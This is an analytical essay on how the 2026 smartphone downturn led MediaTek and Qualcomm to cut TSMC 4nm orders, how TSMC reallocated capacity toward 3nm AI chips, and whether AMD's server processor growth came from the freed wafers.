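UNISOC, a Chinese designer of inexpensive processors, gained because makers of entry-level phones switched to its 4G chips to save money. In July, Counterpoint listed it among the companies with solid growth in the first half of the year. All of that growth came in the first quarter, when its market share and the size of the market imply that its shipments rose almost 30%. In the second quarter, its share was the same as a year earlier but the market was 21% smaller, which implies that its shipments fell by about as much. By then, even the cheapest processors were selling poorly because phone makers were dropping the phones that used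 them.

Processor shipments fell another 21% in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in ePrice's *跟著手機一起跌，第三季全球手機處理器衰退 21%*. Counterpoint's July forecast of a 14% fall for all of 2026 now looks too optimistic, because if the four quarters are about equal in size, it would require a fall of only 6% in the fourth. DIGITIMES estimated in November that shipments would fall nearly 20% for the year (Wang, 2026, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*). If processor shipments fall 20% in the fourth quarter, the drop that IDC's forecast implies for phones, the year will end about 17–18% down, closer to DIGITIMES' estimate.

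The drop in shipments soon exceeded the cut reported in April. MediaTek and Qualcomm's combined share fell from 63% to 54% in the first half of 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google Pixel’s Tensor grows as global smartphone shipments continue to fall*. With about 600 million phones shipped in the first half of 2025 and 15% fewer a year later, that means the two companies shipped about 100 million fewer processors, or around 17 million a month. This estimate happens to match Index.vn's figure, but it includes chips from every node and foundry.

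If MediaTek and Qualcomm ship 25% fewer processors in 2026, they will need about 190 million fewer. If a third of those would have been made on TSMC's 4nm and 5nm lines, at 700 chips per wafer, the reduction is roughly 90,000 wafers over the year, or 7,500 a month. The one-third share is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. Still, the capacity the two companies freed was probably several times the April total and well below 20,000 wafers a month.

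### Other reasons for the cuts

Memory prices reduced orders partly because phone makers used processors they already had. Processor shipments fell ten percentage points more than phone shipments in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint. In a market of about 300 million phones a quarter, that gap is about 30 million processors. If processor and phone shipments were equal a year earlier, phone makers took about that many processors from stock. This alone is more than the 15 to 20 million chips in the April reports.

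Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone SoC Sales by Top Smartphone OEMs* (2026) supports this reading. It shows processor "sales" falling 11% in the same quarter, as much as phones did. The figure probably counts processors inside phones that makers sold. By the third quarter, processors and phones were falling at about the same rate, so the correction seems to have ended. Orders stayed low because phone makers were building fewer phones.

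MediaTek and Qualcomm also lost customers to other processors. If they had kept their 63% share in the first half, their shipments would have fallen by only a little over half as much. Memory prices also caused much of this loss, since sales of the cheap Android phones that use their chips suffered more than iPhone sales. Separately, Qualcomm lost some Galaxy S26 orders because Samsung put its own Exynos 2600 in some of those phones, after using only Qualcomm chips in the previous series. Those orders were for Qualcomm's newest flagship, a 3nm chip, so losing them can't explain a cut in 4nm orders.

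The move to newer nodes explains only part of the cuts. The Dimensity 9300 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 both date from late 2023, so orders for them would have been shrinking in 2026 anyway. But if migration were the main cause, 3nm orders should have risen as 4nm orders fell. According to Nystedt's summary, the two companies cut both.

MediaTek and Qualcomm also cut orders in 2022 and 2023, when memory was cheap and plentiful, so a cut in orders is not in itself a sign of a memory shortage. TechNode's *Qualcomm and MediaTek cut 5G chip orders due to weak demand* (2022) cites a May 2022 report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that they planned to cut another 30% of their 5G chip orders for the second half of that year because Chinese phone makers were ordering less. Liu and Strom's *Sluggish demand in China prompts Qualcomm, MediaTek to cut wafer starts* reports that they also reduced wafer starts after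 a disappointing Chinese shopping festival in June 2023. The argument that memory caused the 2026 cuts rests on which phones lost the most sales and on what Qualcomm told investors. In 2023 both companies also lowered their chip prices to win back customers, whereas in 2026 they were raising them while sales fell.

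## What TSMC did with its 4nm and 5nm lines

When MediaTek and Qualcomm gave up 4nm wafers in the spring of 2026, TSMC could sell the slots to another customer with a 4nm or 5nm chip. It could also use the machines for some steps in making 3nm wafers, convert the line to 3nm permanently, or leave it idle.

### How a foundry plans and reassigns capacity

TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on 16 July in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. To plan its factories, TSMC collects forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies that buy their chips, and compares them with its own view of the market. It doesn't simply add up the forecasts, because every chief executive expects to do well. For AI chips, TSMC also checks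 the progress of customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage.

Closer to production, customers order wafers for particular months, and some pay in advance to reserve capacity. If a customer cuts its forecast before TSMC starts the wafers, TSMC only has to fill the empty slot. The quickest way is to take an order on the same node from a customer whose design and masks are ready.

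Machines on an underused line can also do some of the work of a busy one. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (16 April 2026), Wei described "flexible capacity support" among the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes. This probably includes moving certain layers of 3nm wafers to other factories, which SemiAnalysis reported in March that TSMC was doing. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and many of them don't need the newest equipment. TSMC can stop sharing machines when orders for the older node return, but converting a line is hard to undo.

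Wei said in April that TSMC doesn't "play favorites" among customers when capacity is tight. SemiAnalysis disagrees, calling TSMC a "kingmaker" that gives AI customers clear priority over phones and PCs. It says TSMC does this because AI chips are larger, sell for more and account for most of its growth. TSMC also seems willing to steer customers away from its oldest lines. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) found that TSMC had raised prices by 3–5% for small customers using 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size, but not for large ones. Counterpoint thinks TSMC wanted the small customers to leave so that it could free up space and engineers.

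### TSMC's revenue in 2026

TSMC reports revenue by node and by product type. Its high-performance computing (HPC) category includes AI chips. The third-quarter figures below come from 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*, and the others come from TSMC's calls.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion |
| 2nm | not listed | 3% | 8% |
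| 3nm | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| 5nm, including 4nm | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| 7nm | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| HPC | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphones | 26% | 22% | 21% |

TSMC's revenue from 5nm and 4nm hardly changed even as their share fell, so the falling share doesn't show that the lines were emptying. Multiplying the shares by total revenue gives about $12.9 billion in the first quarter, $13.3 billion in the second and $13.1 billion in the third. These amounts are somewhat too high, because the shares cover only wafer revenue while the total includes packaging and other services, but the trend should be about right.

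A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, 5nm and 4nm brought in 37% of wafer revenue, according to AZ Big Media. TSMC (2025) reported a total of $33.1 billion, so these nodes brought in about $12.2 billion. Over the following year, their revenue rose about 7%, but their share fell by nine points because 3nm revenue doubled and 2nm began to bring in revenue.

This is hard to reconcile with the "increasingly idle" 4nm lines that Saleem described in the spring. Orders cut in April should have shown up in TSMC's revenue by the third quarter, but the drop of about 1% that quarter is within the rounding error of the published shares. Higher prices may have hidden some loss of volume, and heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* mentions that people expected TSMC to charge more. But if phone designers had stopped using much of this capacity,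 other customers must have taken up most of it.

TSMC's revenue from phones fell 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, then rose 10% in the third, even though processor shipments that quarter were down 21% from a year earlier. The new flagship processors that went into production that summer were 2nm chips, which cost much more than the mid-range chips that phone makers had stopped ordering.

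Asked in April about memory prices, Wei said they had "some impact" on phones and PCs and that the market was a little softer. Wei added that expensive phones were doing better, which helped TSMC. In July, Wei described price-sensitive markets as "being challenged" by rising component prices, and TSMC repeated the point in October, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. The phone slump did little damage to TSMC as a whole, and over the same three calls the company raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from above 30% to slightly above 40%, then to around 44%.

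### Why 3nm ran short

Until 2026, TSMC made 3nm chips mostly for phones and PCs. Then nearly all the main AI processors moved to 3nm at about the same time. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs from the seventh version on, Amazon's Trainium3 and Meta's MTIA. AMD had already moved its MI350X to 3nm, and parts of its next AI processor also use it. Nvidia's new server CPU, several networking chips that connect AI processors, and some HBM base chips also need 3nm wafers.

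TSMC had not built enough capacity to meet AI demand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but the company's yearly investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC also usually did not add capacity to a node once it reached its planned size. By March 2026, SemiAnalysis expected the 3nm lines to run at more than 100% of rated capacity in the second half of the year, with no cleanroom space for more machines.

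SemiAnalysis estimated that AI chips would take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Part of that increase comes from phone designers moving to 2nm, which some of them would have done anyway. In July an analyst asked Wei whether demand for 3nm and newer chips exceeded supply by more than 30–50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

TSMC broke with its usual practice and planned three more 3nm factories, none of which could make chips in 2026. In April, it expected the factory in Tainan, southern Taiwan, to begin production in the first half of 2027, the one in Arizona in the second half of 2027, and the one in Japan in 2028. By October, it had moved Arizona's start date slightly earlier and added another Tainan factory, due to begin production in the first half of 2028.

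### What phones could release for AI

Phone designers were the largest group of 3nm customers outside AI, so a fall in phone sales could free wafers that AI companies badly wanted. SemiAnalysis worked out how many more AI processors TSMC could make with those wafers. It estimated that phone designers had ordered 437,000 3nm wafers for 2026, expecting phone sales to grow slightly.

| Share of phone wafers released | 3nm wafers | Extra Nvidia Rubin processors | Or extra Google TPU v7 processors |
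|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The Rubin numbers don't look proportional because they are rounded. At 25%, each wafer yields about 6.4 processors. At that rate, 22,000 wafers yield 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million.

Six processors per wafer is a cautious estimate. Nvidia builds each Rubin around two dies of nearly the largest size that chipmaking machines can print. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer, enough for 30 processors if none were defective. SemiAnalysis may have allowed for defects and for the other 3nm chips that a Rubin system needs, such as its CPU and network switches.

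IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026. If 3nm phone orders fell by as much, that would free about 61,000 wafers, enough for about 0.4 million Rubins at the same rate. The real number is probably lower, because 3nm processors go into expensive phones, whose sales held up better than those of cheap ones.

AI companies can use the extra wafers only if they also get more HBM and packaging. SemiAnalysis thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Some of the freed 3nm wafers could therefore have produced AI dies that nobody had the capacity to package.

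These calculations are all for 3nm wafers. The 20,000 to 30,000 wafers in Wccftech's April report were 4nm wafers, although the lower figure happens to be close to SemiAnalysis's 5% case. TSMC can't make a Rubin on a 4nm line without first converting the line.

### The reported conversion of 4nm lines

Citing an unnamed Taiwanese publication, Saleem reported in the spring that phone customers other than Apple had begun to adjust their 4nm forecasts and that TSMC was converting 4nm lines to 3nm. TSMC could reportedly reuse 80–90% of the equipment and expected the work to take 6 to 12 months.

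In April Wei said TSMC would "continue to convert 5-nanometer tools" for 3nm production in Tainan, and the company was still doing so in July and October. The same tools make 4nm chips, so this is consistent with the report, but TSMC did not give the percentage or the timetable when it described the conversion in April and July.

TSMC presented the conversion, along with its new factories, as a way to meet demand for 3nm chips from AI customers. It didn't confirm the reported reason for converting. Its use of "continue" means the conversion had begun before the 16 April call, when the first reports of MediaTek's and Qualcomm's cuts were only two weeks old. The cuts may have led TSMC to convert more machines or convert them sooner, but they probably didn't start the program.

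The 80–90% figure is plausible. TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes use the same basic type of transistor, while 2nm uses a new one. But a 3nm wafer goes through more steps than a 4nm wafer, so a line that keeps most of its machines will still make fewer wafers after conversion.

Conversion is attractive mainly because it is fast. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. A conversion that started in April 2026 would finish between October 2026 and April 2027, and the first finished wafers would follow some months later. Such a conversion therefore can't have caused the rise of about 70% in 3nm revenue between the first and third quarters. That growth must have come from earlier conversions, higher output or prices on existing lines, or 3nm equipment that TSMC had already ordered.

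Converting only the lines that phones had left would not have ended the shortage. Phones and other non-AI chips accounted for a little over 40% of 3nm output, so at 437,000 phone wafers a year, total 3nm production was more than a million wafers a year, or roughly 90,000 a month. If the April cut totaled 25,000 wafers over a year, it freed about 2,100 a month, which would add only about 2% to 3nm production even if no output were lost to the extra steps. The larger estimate of 7,500 wafers a month, based on the fall in processor shipments, would add about 8%.

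Converting these lines to 3nm also has drawbacks for TSMC. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, noted in April that nodes earn very high margins once their machines are fully depreciated. 3nm, by contrast, was not expected to reach the company's average margin until the second half of 2026. A line also produces less for months while it is being converted. If another customer would take the same 4nm slots for years, selling them would be simpler than converting the line.

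TSMC therefore had little reason to convert a line because of a single bad year for phones. Nvidia's move from Blackwell, a 4nm AI processor, to Rubin, a 3nm one, was a better reason, because it would shift a large part of Nvidia's orders from 4nm to 3nm during 2026 and 2027. TSMC would have needed to move capacity in the same direction even if phone sales had been fine.

### Who else wanted 4nm wafers

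TSMC's 5nm and 3nm lines ran at full capacity in the third quarter of 2025, according to Chen and Chen's *TSMC 3Q25 earnings hit a record high with gross margin near 60%*. The 4nm slots that phone designers gave up a few months later had several possible buyers.

Nvidia was probably the biggest customer for the freed wafers. SemiAnalysis expected Blackwell to ship in higher volumes than its successor, Rubin, throughout 2026. Each Blackwell processor uses two very large dies, so at a cautious estimate of 6.4 processors per wafer, 20,000 to 30,000 wafers would make about 130,000 to 190,000 processors. Nvidia could have taken the entire April cut if it could get enough HBM and packaging. Its older Hopper processors and Grace, the CPU it pairs with many Blackwells, are also 4nm chips. SemiAnalysis found in March that Hopper rental prices were still rising.

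AMD has both AI processors and server CPUs in this generation. heise online names its Instinct MI300 series, along with Blackwell, among the AI chips that kept TSMC's 5nm revenue high. AMD's CPUs compete for wafers with other designers' CPUs. Wei said in July that nearly all companies designing server CPUs, whatever the architecture, are TSMC customers. Counterpoint Research expected server CPU shipments to grow 15% in 2026.

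MediaTek and Qualcomm may also have kept some of the slots for their own non-phone chips, which would have left less for everyone else.

### Can both accounts be true?

In the spring, Saleem wrote that TSMC was converting the 4nm lines that phone designers no longer needed. In May, Saleem wrote that AMD was taking up the capacity those designers had given up. Both articles use the same figure of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, but Saleem doesn't explain in the second what happened to the conversion.

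Once TSMC has converted a line to 3nm, the line no longer makes AMD's 4nm and 5nm processors. AMD could gain from the new 3nm capacity, since its MI350X is a 3nm chip, but the May story is about AMD taking over 4nm and 5nm capacity.

Both accounts can be true if TSMC divided the capacity. For example, if the phone designers freed capacity for 7,500 wafers a month and TSMC converted the machines that had made 5,000 of them, 2,500 a month would remain for 4nm and 5nm chips. AMD would have to share those with Nvidia and other customers.

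AMD could also have used the slots before TSMC converted the lines. TSMC can convert a line in stages, and the machines it hasn't reached yet can keep making 4nm wafers. A customer with a finished design could use that capacity for a quarter or two. This would increase AMD's supply only temporarily.

TSMC hasn't published how much capacity it converted. A Goldman Sachs analyst said on the July call that the company's technology symposium earlier in 2026 showed combined 3nm and 5nm capacity growing about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. The combined figure doesn't show how many machines moved from one node to the other.

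## Whether AMD took up the freed capacity

AMD was one of several companies that could have used the 4nm and 5nm slots phone designers gave up. Saleem singled AMD out because of one answer its chief executive, Lisa Su, gave on an earnings call on 5 May 2026.

### Su's answer

Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how much of AMD's growth in server processors came from selling more of them and how much from higher prices. Su replied that unit sales and prices both rose in the first quarter, but that the growth was "much more unit-driven" (AMD, 2026). She said AMD was selling more of its newest processors, the Turin family, and "a lot of Genoas".

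Su was comparing volume with price. A chip designer can sell more chips because it ordered more wafers a year ago, because it moved wafers from another product, or because a rival canceled an order. Su didn't say which applied. Nobody on the call mentioned MediaTek, Qualcomm or capacity that phone companies had given up.

Su said that AMD was working with its suppliers to "meaningfully increase our wafer and back end capacities" (the back end is packaging and testing). This supports the part of Saleem's claim that AMD was getting more wafers, but it doesn't show whether they came from the freed capacity.

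### How an inference became a confirmation

Saleem first writes that AMD "appears to have moved in" as the phone designers left, then in the next paragraph that Su has "confirmed" it, and offers the quotation about units as proof. Saleem cites no other source for the claim, whether from AMD, TSMC or a supplier.

KOCPC went further a few days later, writing that Su's remarks "directly confirm" that AMD was taking over the capacity on a large scale. It probably took the quotation from Wccftech. Su had called Genoa "the Zen 4 family", after its core design, but both sites give the phrase as "Zen core family".

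Digital Citizen's *AMD gains extra TSMC capacity as smartphone chip demand slows* states the claim as fact in its headline, but its text says only that AMD "appears" to benefit. AggroFeed's *AMD Capitalizes on Smartphone Sector Downturn as Qualcomm and MediaTek Retreat* credits Wccftech. Neither article adds evidence, and no independent supply-chain report seems to have followed. The claim about AMD is therefore more weakly sourced than the order cuts, which up to three separate sources described.

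*AMD (Trans)* (2026), Dolphin Research's summary of the call, mistakenly reports Su as saying that Genoa was shrinking as a share of sales, which would count against Saleem's account. In AMD's transcript, Su calls Genoa "very strong" and says that Milan, the generation before it, had come down.

### Which AMD chips could use the slots

An EPYC processor combines several small compute dies, which contain the cores, with a larger die that handles memory and connections. Each Genoa compute die has eight cores, so the 96-core model has 12 compute dies. Standard Turin processors have up to 16, while a denser version of Turin has smaller cores and is made on a newer node.

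| AMD product | Node of the compute dies | Could use 4nm or 5nm slots |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC Milan (third generation) | 7nm | no |
| EPYC Genoa (fourth generation) | 5nm | yes |
| EPYC Turin, standard (fifth generation) | 4nm | yes |
| EPYC Turin, dense (fifth generation) | 3nm | no |
| EPYC Venice (sixth generation) | 2nm | no |
| Ryzen 7000 and 9000 desktop processors | 5nm and 4nm | yes |
| Instinct MI300 AI processors | 5nm | yes |
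| Instinct MI350 AI processors | 3nm | no |
| Instinct MI455X AI processor | 2nm | no |

KOCPC lists Turin as a 4nm and 5nm product, which leaves out the dense version, a 3nm chip. Cloud companies are the natural buyers of the dense version because they want as many cores as possible in each server. AMD doesn't publish separate sales figures for the two versions, so a rise in Turin sales may partly come from 3nm chips.

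Phone chips and AMD's processors have competed for the same lines before. WhatPSU carried a 2023 report that TSMC's 4nm lines were full, with customers including Apple and Qualcomm, leaving AMD short of wafers for a laptop processor. AMD was reportedly adapting the design for Samsung's factories. A fall in phone orders could therefore free capacity for AMD.

AMD was also already a very large TSMC customer. In late 2022 it was about to become the second-largest buyer of TSMC's 5nm-class wafers, ahead of MediaTek, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in 3DTested's *AMD Set to Become TSMC's Second Largest Customer for 5 nm Products* (2022). A company with that much capacity has other ways to get more server chips besides waiting for capacity that other customers give up.

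### What 20,000 to 30,000 wafers would make

A Genoa compute die measures about 70 square millimeters. By the same approximation as for phone chips, a 300 mm wafer holds about 930 of them. If one in ten is defective, about 840 good dies remain, enough for 70 processors with 12 dies each. The reported 20,000 to 30,000 wafers would make about 1.4 to 2.1 million 96-core Genoa processors.

The true number could be higher, because many Genoas have fewer than 96 cores and need fewer dies, and AMD can sell a die with a faulty core in a cheaper model. But the largest standard Turin needs 16 dies, which would lower the range to about 1.0 to 1.6 million.

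AMD doesn't publish how many server processors it sells, but its market forecasts allow a rough estimate. They imply that all companies together sold about $27 billion of server processors in 2025. If the market grows by 35–50% in 2026, it will reach about $36–40 billion. A slide that AMD (2026) showed in July puts its share of server processor revenue at 46%, and at that share its 2026 revenue from them would be about $17–19 billion. At an average price of $2,500, which is a guess, that comes to about 7 million processors a year.

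On these assumptions, the freed wafers would supply 20–30% of AMD's server processors for a year. The share would be about 12–17% at an average price of $1,500 and 30–50% at $4,000. Even the low end would be useful to a company short of chips. Each wafer would bring in about $175,000 at the middle price, so AMD had a strong incentive to take any slot TSMC offered.

The calculation also helps in judging whether the April figure was a total or a monthly rate. At 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, AMD could have made 17 to 25 million extra 96-core processors a year. That is more than twice its estimated total sales, so AMD could not have absorbed that much capacity alone. The 7,500 wafers a month estimated from the fall in phone processor shipments would be enough for about 6 million a year, still nearly as many as AMD sells.

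AMD can turn extra 4nm capacity into more processors only if it also has the other parts they need. Every Genoa and Turin processor needs a large connection die, which TSMC makes on an older 6nm process, and a package. Su told analysts in August that AMD had acted early to secure wafers, packaging capacity and substrates, the small circuit boards inside a package.

### Why AI agents need server processors

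AMD had good reason to want more wafers, because AI agents need CPUs as well as GPUs. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, deciding what to do next. The model runs on a GPU, but its searches and code run on a CPU, which also keeps track of the steps and of other agents working at the same time.

AMD described this demand to investors as early as August 2025, saying that each token a GPU generates triggers several CPU-heavy tasks. Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, because a model usually generates many tokens between outside actions. But an agent that works for an hour may take hundreds of these actions, while a chatbot answering a question may take none.

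Su divides the market into general-purpose servers, CPUs that feed data to AI processors, and CPUs that run AI agents' tasks. In May, Su expected general-purpose servers to grow by a little over 10% a year and agents to account for most of the rest of the market's growth. AI data centers used to have one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, and Su sees them moving toward one CPU per GPU. Counterpoint's estimate of one CPU for every two GPUs would put the industry partway through that shift.

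AMD has raised its forecast for the 2030 server processor market twice since November 2025. Dividing each forecast by five years of its predicted growth gives the implied market size for 2025.

| Date of forecast | Growth per year | Market in 2030 | Implied market in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 18% | about $60 billion | $26 billion |
| May 2026 | over 35% | over $120 billion | $27 billion |
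| August 2026 | over 50% | about $220 billion | $29 billion |

The August forecast comes from CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026). The starting point hardly changes, so nearly all of the difference comes from compounding a higher growth rate over five years. AMD sells these processors, so it benefits when investors expect a large market. Su said in August that agents were still the smallest of the three parts of the market, though the fastest-growing. The $220 billion therefore depends mostly on sales that haven't happened yet.

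However, AMD did need more chips in 2026. Su told analysts in August that the supply of server processors had been tight throughout the first half because much of the demand "was unforecast". This is the best argument for Saleem's claim, because TSMC normally plans capacity years ahead, and a customer that suddenly needs more chips has to find slots that someone else no longer wants. AMD already had finished designs and masks for both nodes, and buyers were waiting.

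### First-quarter sales came too early

Saleem's evidence is too early to show whether AMD took up the freed capacity. AMD's first quarter ended on 28 March 2026, and the first reports of the phone chip cuts appeared on 1 April. A 4nm or 5nm wafer typically takes about three months to process, and packaging and testing the dies takes weeks more before AMD can ship a processor.

AMD's accounts suggest an even longer delay. At the end of March, AMD held $8.0 billion of inventory, or about five months' worth, based on the quarter's $4.6 billion cost of sales excluding accounting charges for past acquisitions (AMD, 2026). The inventory also includes AI processors and PC chips, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a Genoa takes to sell.

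TSMC must therefore have started most of the wafers for AMD's first-quarter 2026 sales during 2025. TSMC's 5nm lines were full in the third quarter of that year. In the fourth quarter, phone shipments were still growing and MediaTek had unusually strong sales. There was little sign then that phone designers were leaving capacity for AMD to use.

MediaTek and Qualcomm could have cut their orders before anyone reported it. But even if AMD had taken over one of their slots in early January, the wafer would not have been finished until April. AMD also did not sell down its stock in expectation of new wafers, since its inventory grew by $125 million during the quarter.

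When Su said in May that AMD was shipping many Genoas, she was describing a pattern at least nine months old. AMD had reported sustained demand for its older server processors in August 2025. On the company's previous call, in February, Su had described sales of fourth-generation EPYC as "also robust", according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2026).

### Other places AMD could have found chips

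AMD can get server chips more quickly by using compute dies made for its desktop PC processors. The Ryzen 7000 series uses the same type of compute die as Genoa, and the Ryzen 9000 series uses the same type as standard Turin. If desktop sales weaken, AMD can put dies it has already made into server packages, provided they meet the stricter power limits. The dies then need only packaging and testing, so the switch takes weeks rather than months.

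On the May call, Cantor Fitzgerald analyst C.J. Muse assumed that AMD was doing something like this and asked what moving "logic tiles" (compute dies) from PCs to data centers would do to PC prices. Su discussed PC demand and prices but neither confirmed nor denied the transfer. In Dolphin Research's summary, the question presents Muse's assumption as fact, much as happened with Saleem's inference about phone capacity.

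Su said that desktop sales had been a little soft in the first quarter because of memory and component prices, so the PC explanation fits the timing better than the phone explanation. Memory prices would still be a factor, but the freed chips would be AMD's own.

The quantities may be modest, though. An eight-core desktop processor has one compute die and a 96-core Genoa server processor has twelve, so a million unsold desktop processors would free enough dies for about 83,000 Genoas. AMD's PC revenue also rose 26% in the first quarter. Much of that growth came from notebooks, most of which use a different, single-die processor, so the revenue figure doesn't show how many desktop dies AMD had to spare.

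AMD's AI processors may have freed more 5nm capacity. An MI300X contains roughly as much 5nm silicon as a 96-core Genoa. As customers moved to the MI300X's 3nm successor, the MI350 series, in the second half of 2025, AMD could have used its existing 5nm allocation to make Genoas for sale in early 2026. No source reports either this shift or a takeover of phone capacity. Unlike a takeover of phone capacity, though, this shift would have given TSMC time to make the chips before AMD sold them.

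Gaming chips are a less likely source of 4nm and 5nm capacity than the fall in AMD's gaming revenue suggests, because much of that business is console processors, most of which are made on older nodes. The current Radeon graphics cards use 4nm chips, so weaker sales of those could free wafers for server processors. AMD would have to cancel the graphics wafers before TSMC started them, and the server processors would arrive months later.

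TSMC's Arizona factory could also have supplied wafers. According to a 2025 rumor, AMD dropped a plan to make EPYC parts on Samsung's 4nm process and moved the work to Arizona. TweakTown's *AMD rumor* refers to EPYC processors as a whole in its headline, but its summary describes the order as connection dies, not compute dies. If the summary is right, Arizona would have eased another possible bottleneck without adding any cores.

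AMD is discussing having Samsung make some future CPUs from 2028, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TweakTown's *AMD, Google, Tesla, and Groq turn to Samsung Foundry*. Samsung therefore could not have helped AMD in 2026. The report describes TSMC as fully booked, but the talks concern future products, so they don't rule out some spare capacity on TSMC's 4nm and 5nm lines in the spring.

### Sales in the second and third quarters

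If TSMC started a 4nm wafer for AMD in early April, it would have left the factory around July, and AMD would have sold the processors made from it in August or September. AMD's third quarter ends on 26 September (ServerNews, *Квартальная выручка AMD в ЦОД-сегменте взлетела вдвое*, 2026), so any effect of the phone cuts should begin to appear in that quarter's sales and appear more fully in the fourth quarter's.

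| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | 28 March | 27 June | 26 September |
| Total revenue | $10.3 billion, up 38% | $11.5 billion, up 50% | $13.4 billion, up 45% |
| Data center revenue | $5.8 billion, up 57% | $6.7 billion, up 107% | $8.5 billion, up 97% |
| Server processor revenue | up over 50% | up over 70% | more than doubled |
| PC processor revenue | $2.9 billion, up 26% | $3.1 billion, up 23% | $2.9 billion, up 7% |
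| Gaming revenue | $720 million, up 11% | $779 million, down 31% | $773 million, down 40% |

All changes are from a year earlier. The second-quarter revenue figures come from AMD (2026). The third-quarter data center and server figures come from *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), and the third-quarter PC and gaming figures come from *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (TechSpot, 2026). TechSpot mistakenly says AMD's total revenue grew 97%. It grew 45%, according to *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026).

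AMD's data center revenue is a poor test of whether the company took up the freed capacity, because it combines sales of server processors and AI processors. AI processor revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, and AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third. Neither the MI350 series nor the MI455X could have used the phone designers' 4nm slots.

Server processor revenue is more useful. In May, AMD forecast that this revenue would grow by more than 70% in the second quarter, and it beat that forecast. TSMC had to start nearly all the wafers for those sales before April. Growth therefore rose from over 50% to over 70% before the reported phone cuts could have made much difference, so AMD must have had other ways of getting more chips.

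AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter, while AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. The increase is consistent with extra wafers arriving over the summer, but it also roughly continued an acceleration that had already begun.

AMD would also have needed few extra wafers to beat its forecast. Its data center revenue was about $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If server processors made up $2.5 billion of that, the difference between 80% and 100% growth is $500 million. At $2,500 each, that is 200,000 processors, or about 2,900 wafers of 96-core Genoas. AMD could have shifted that many wafers from its own PC business or bought about a tenth of the freed phone capacity. It could also have made up the revenue by raising prices a little.

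The whole increase was much larger. Doubling sales of $2.5 billion at the same price takes another million processors, or about 14,000 wafers in a single quarter. If the April cut freed a one-time total of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, they would cover growth on that scale for about one and a half to two quarters, even if AMD got all of them. If it freed 7,500 wafers a month, the larger estimate, they would cover it for longer. Not all of the growth needed 4nm or 5nm wafers, since some came from higher prices, dense Turin chips and the first Venice processors.

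Genoa, which Saleem treated as the sign of whether AMD had taken up the capacity, became less prominent. Customers were still expanding their use of both Turin and Genoa in the second quarter, Su said in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026). By the third quarter, according to Kovar, Su was emphasizing Turin, which had become the most widely deployed EPYC generation in public clouds. AMD could still have taken over phone capacity, because standard Turin is a 4nm product and the original reports were about 4nm wafers. But some Turins are 3nm, which makes it harder to tell how much of the growth came from the 4nm and 5nm lines.

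Gaming revenue in the third quarter was 40% lower than a year earlier but slightly higher than in the first quarter. AMD therefore did not free a large amount of additional gaming capacity between those quarters, although it may have done so in late 2025. PC revenue fell from the second quarter to the third, with desktop processors contributing little, so AMD may have had more desktop dies to spare by the autumn. Using those dies in servers would have the same effect on server sales as using capacity freed by phone chipmakers.

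Wafers started in the spring and summer are most likely to show up in AMD's fourth-quarter revenue, which the company expects to be about $17 billion. But their effect will be hard to see in the total, because shipments of Helios, AMD's new system of MI455X and Venice processors, are due to rise steeply, and both chips are made on 2nm.

AMD predicted on its November call that server processor revenue could double in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Su expects Turin and Genoa to keep selling alongside Venice, so AMD will still need 4nm and 5nm wafers. But as customers move to Venice, AMD will need 2nm wafers instead, and it has to compete for them with the makers of new flagship phones.
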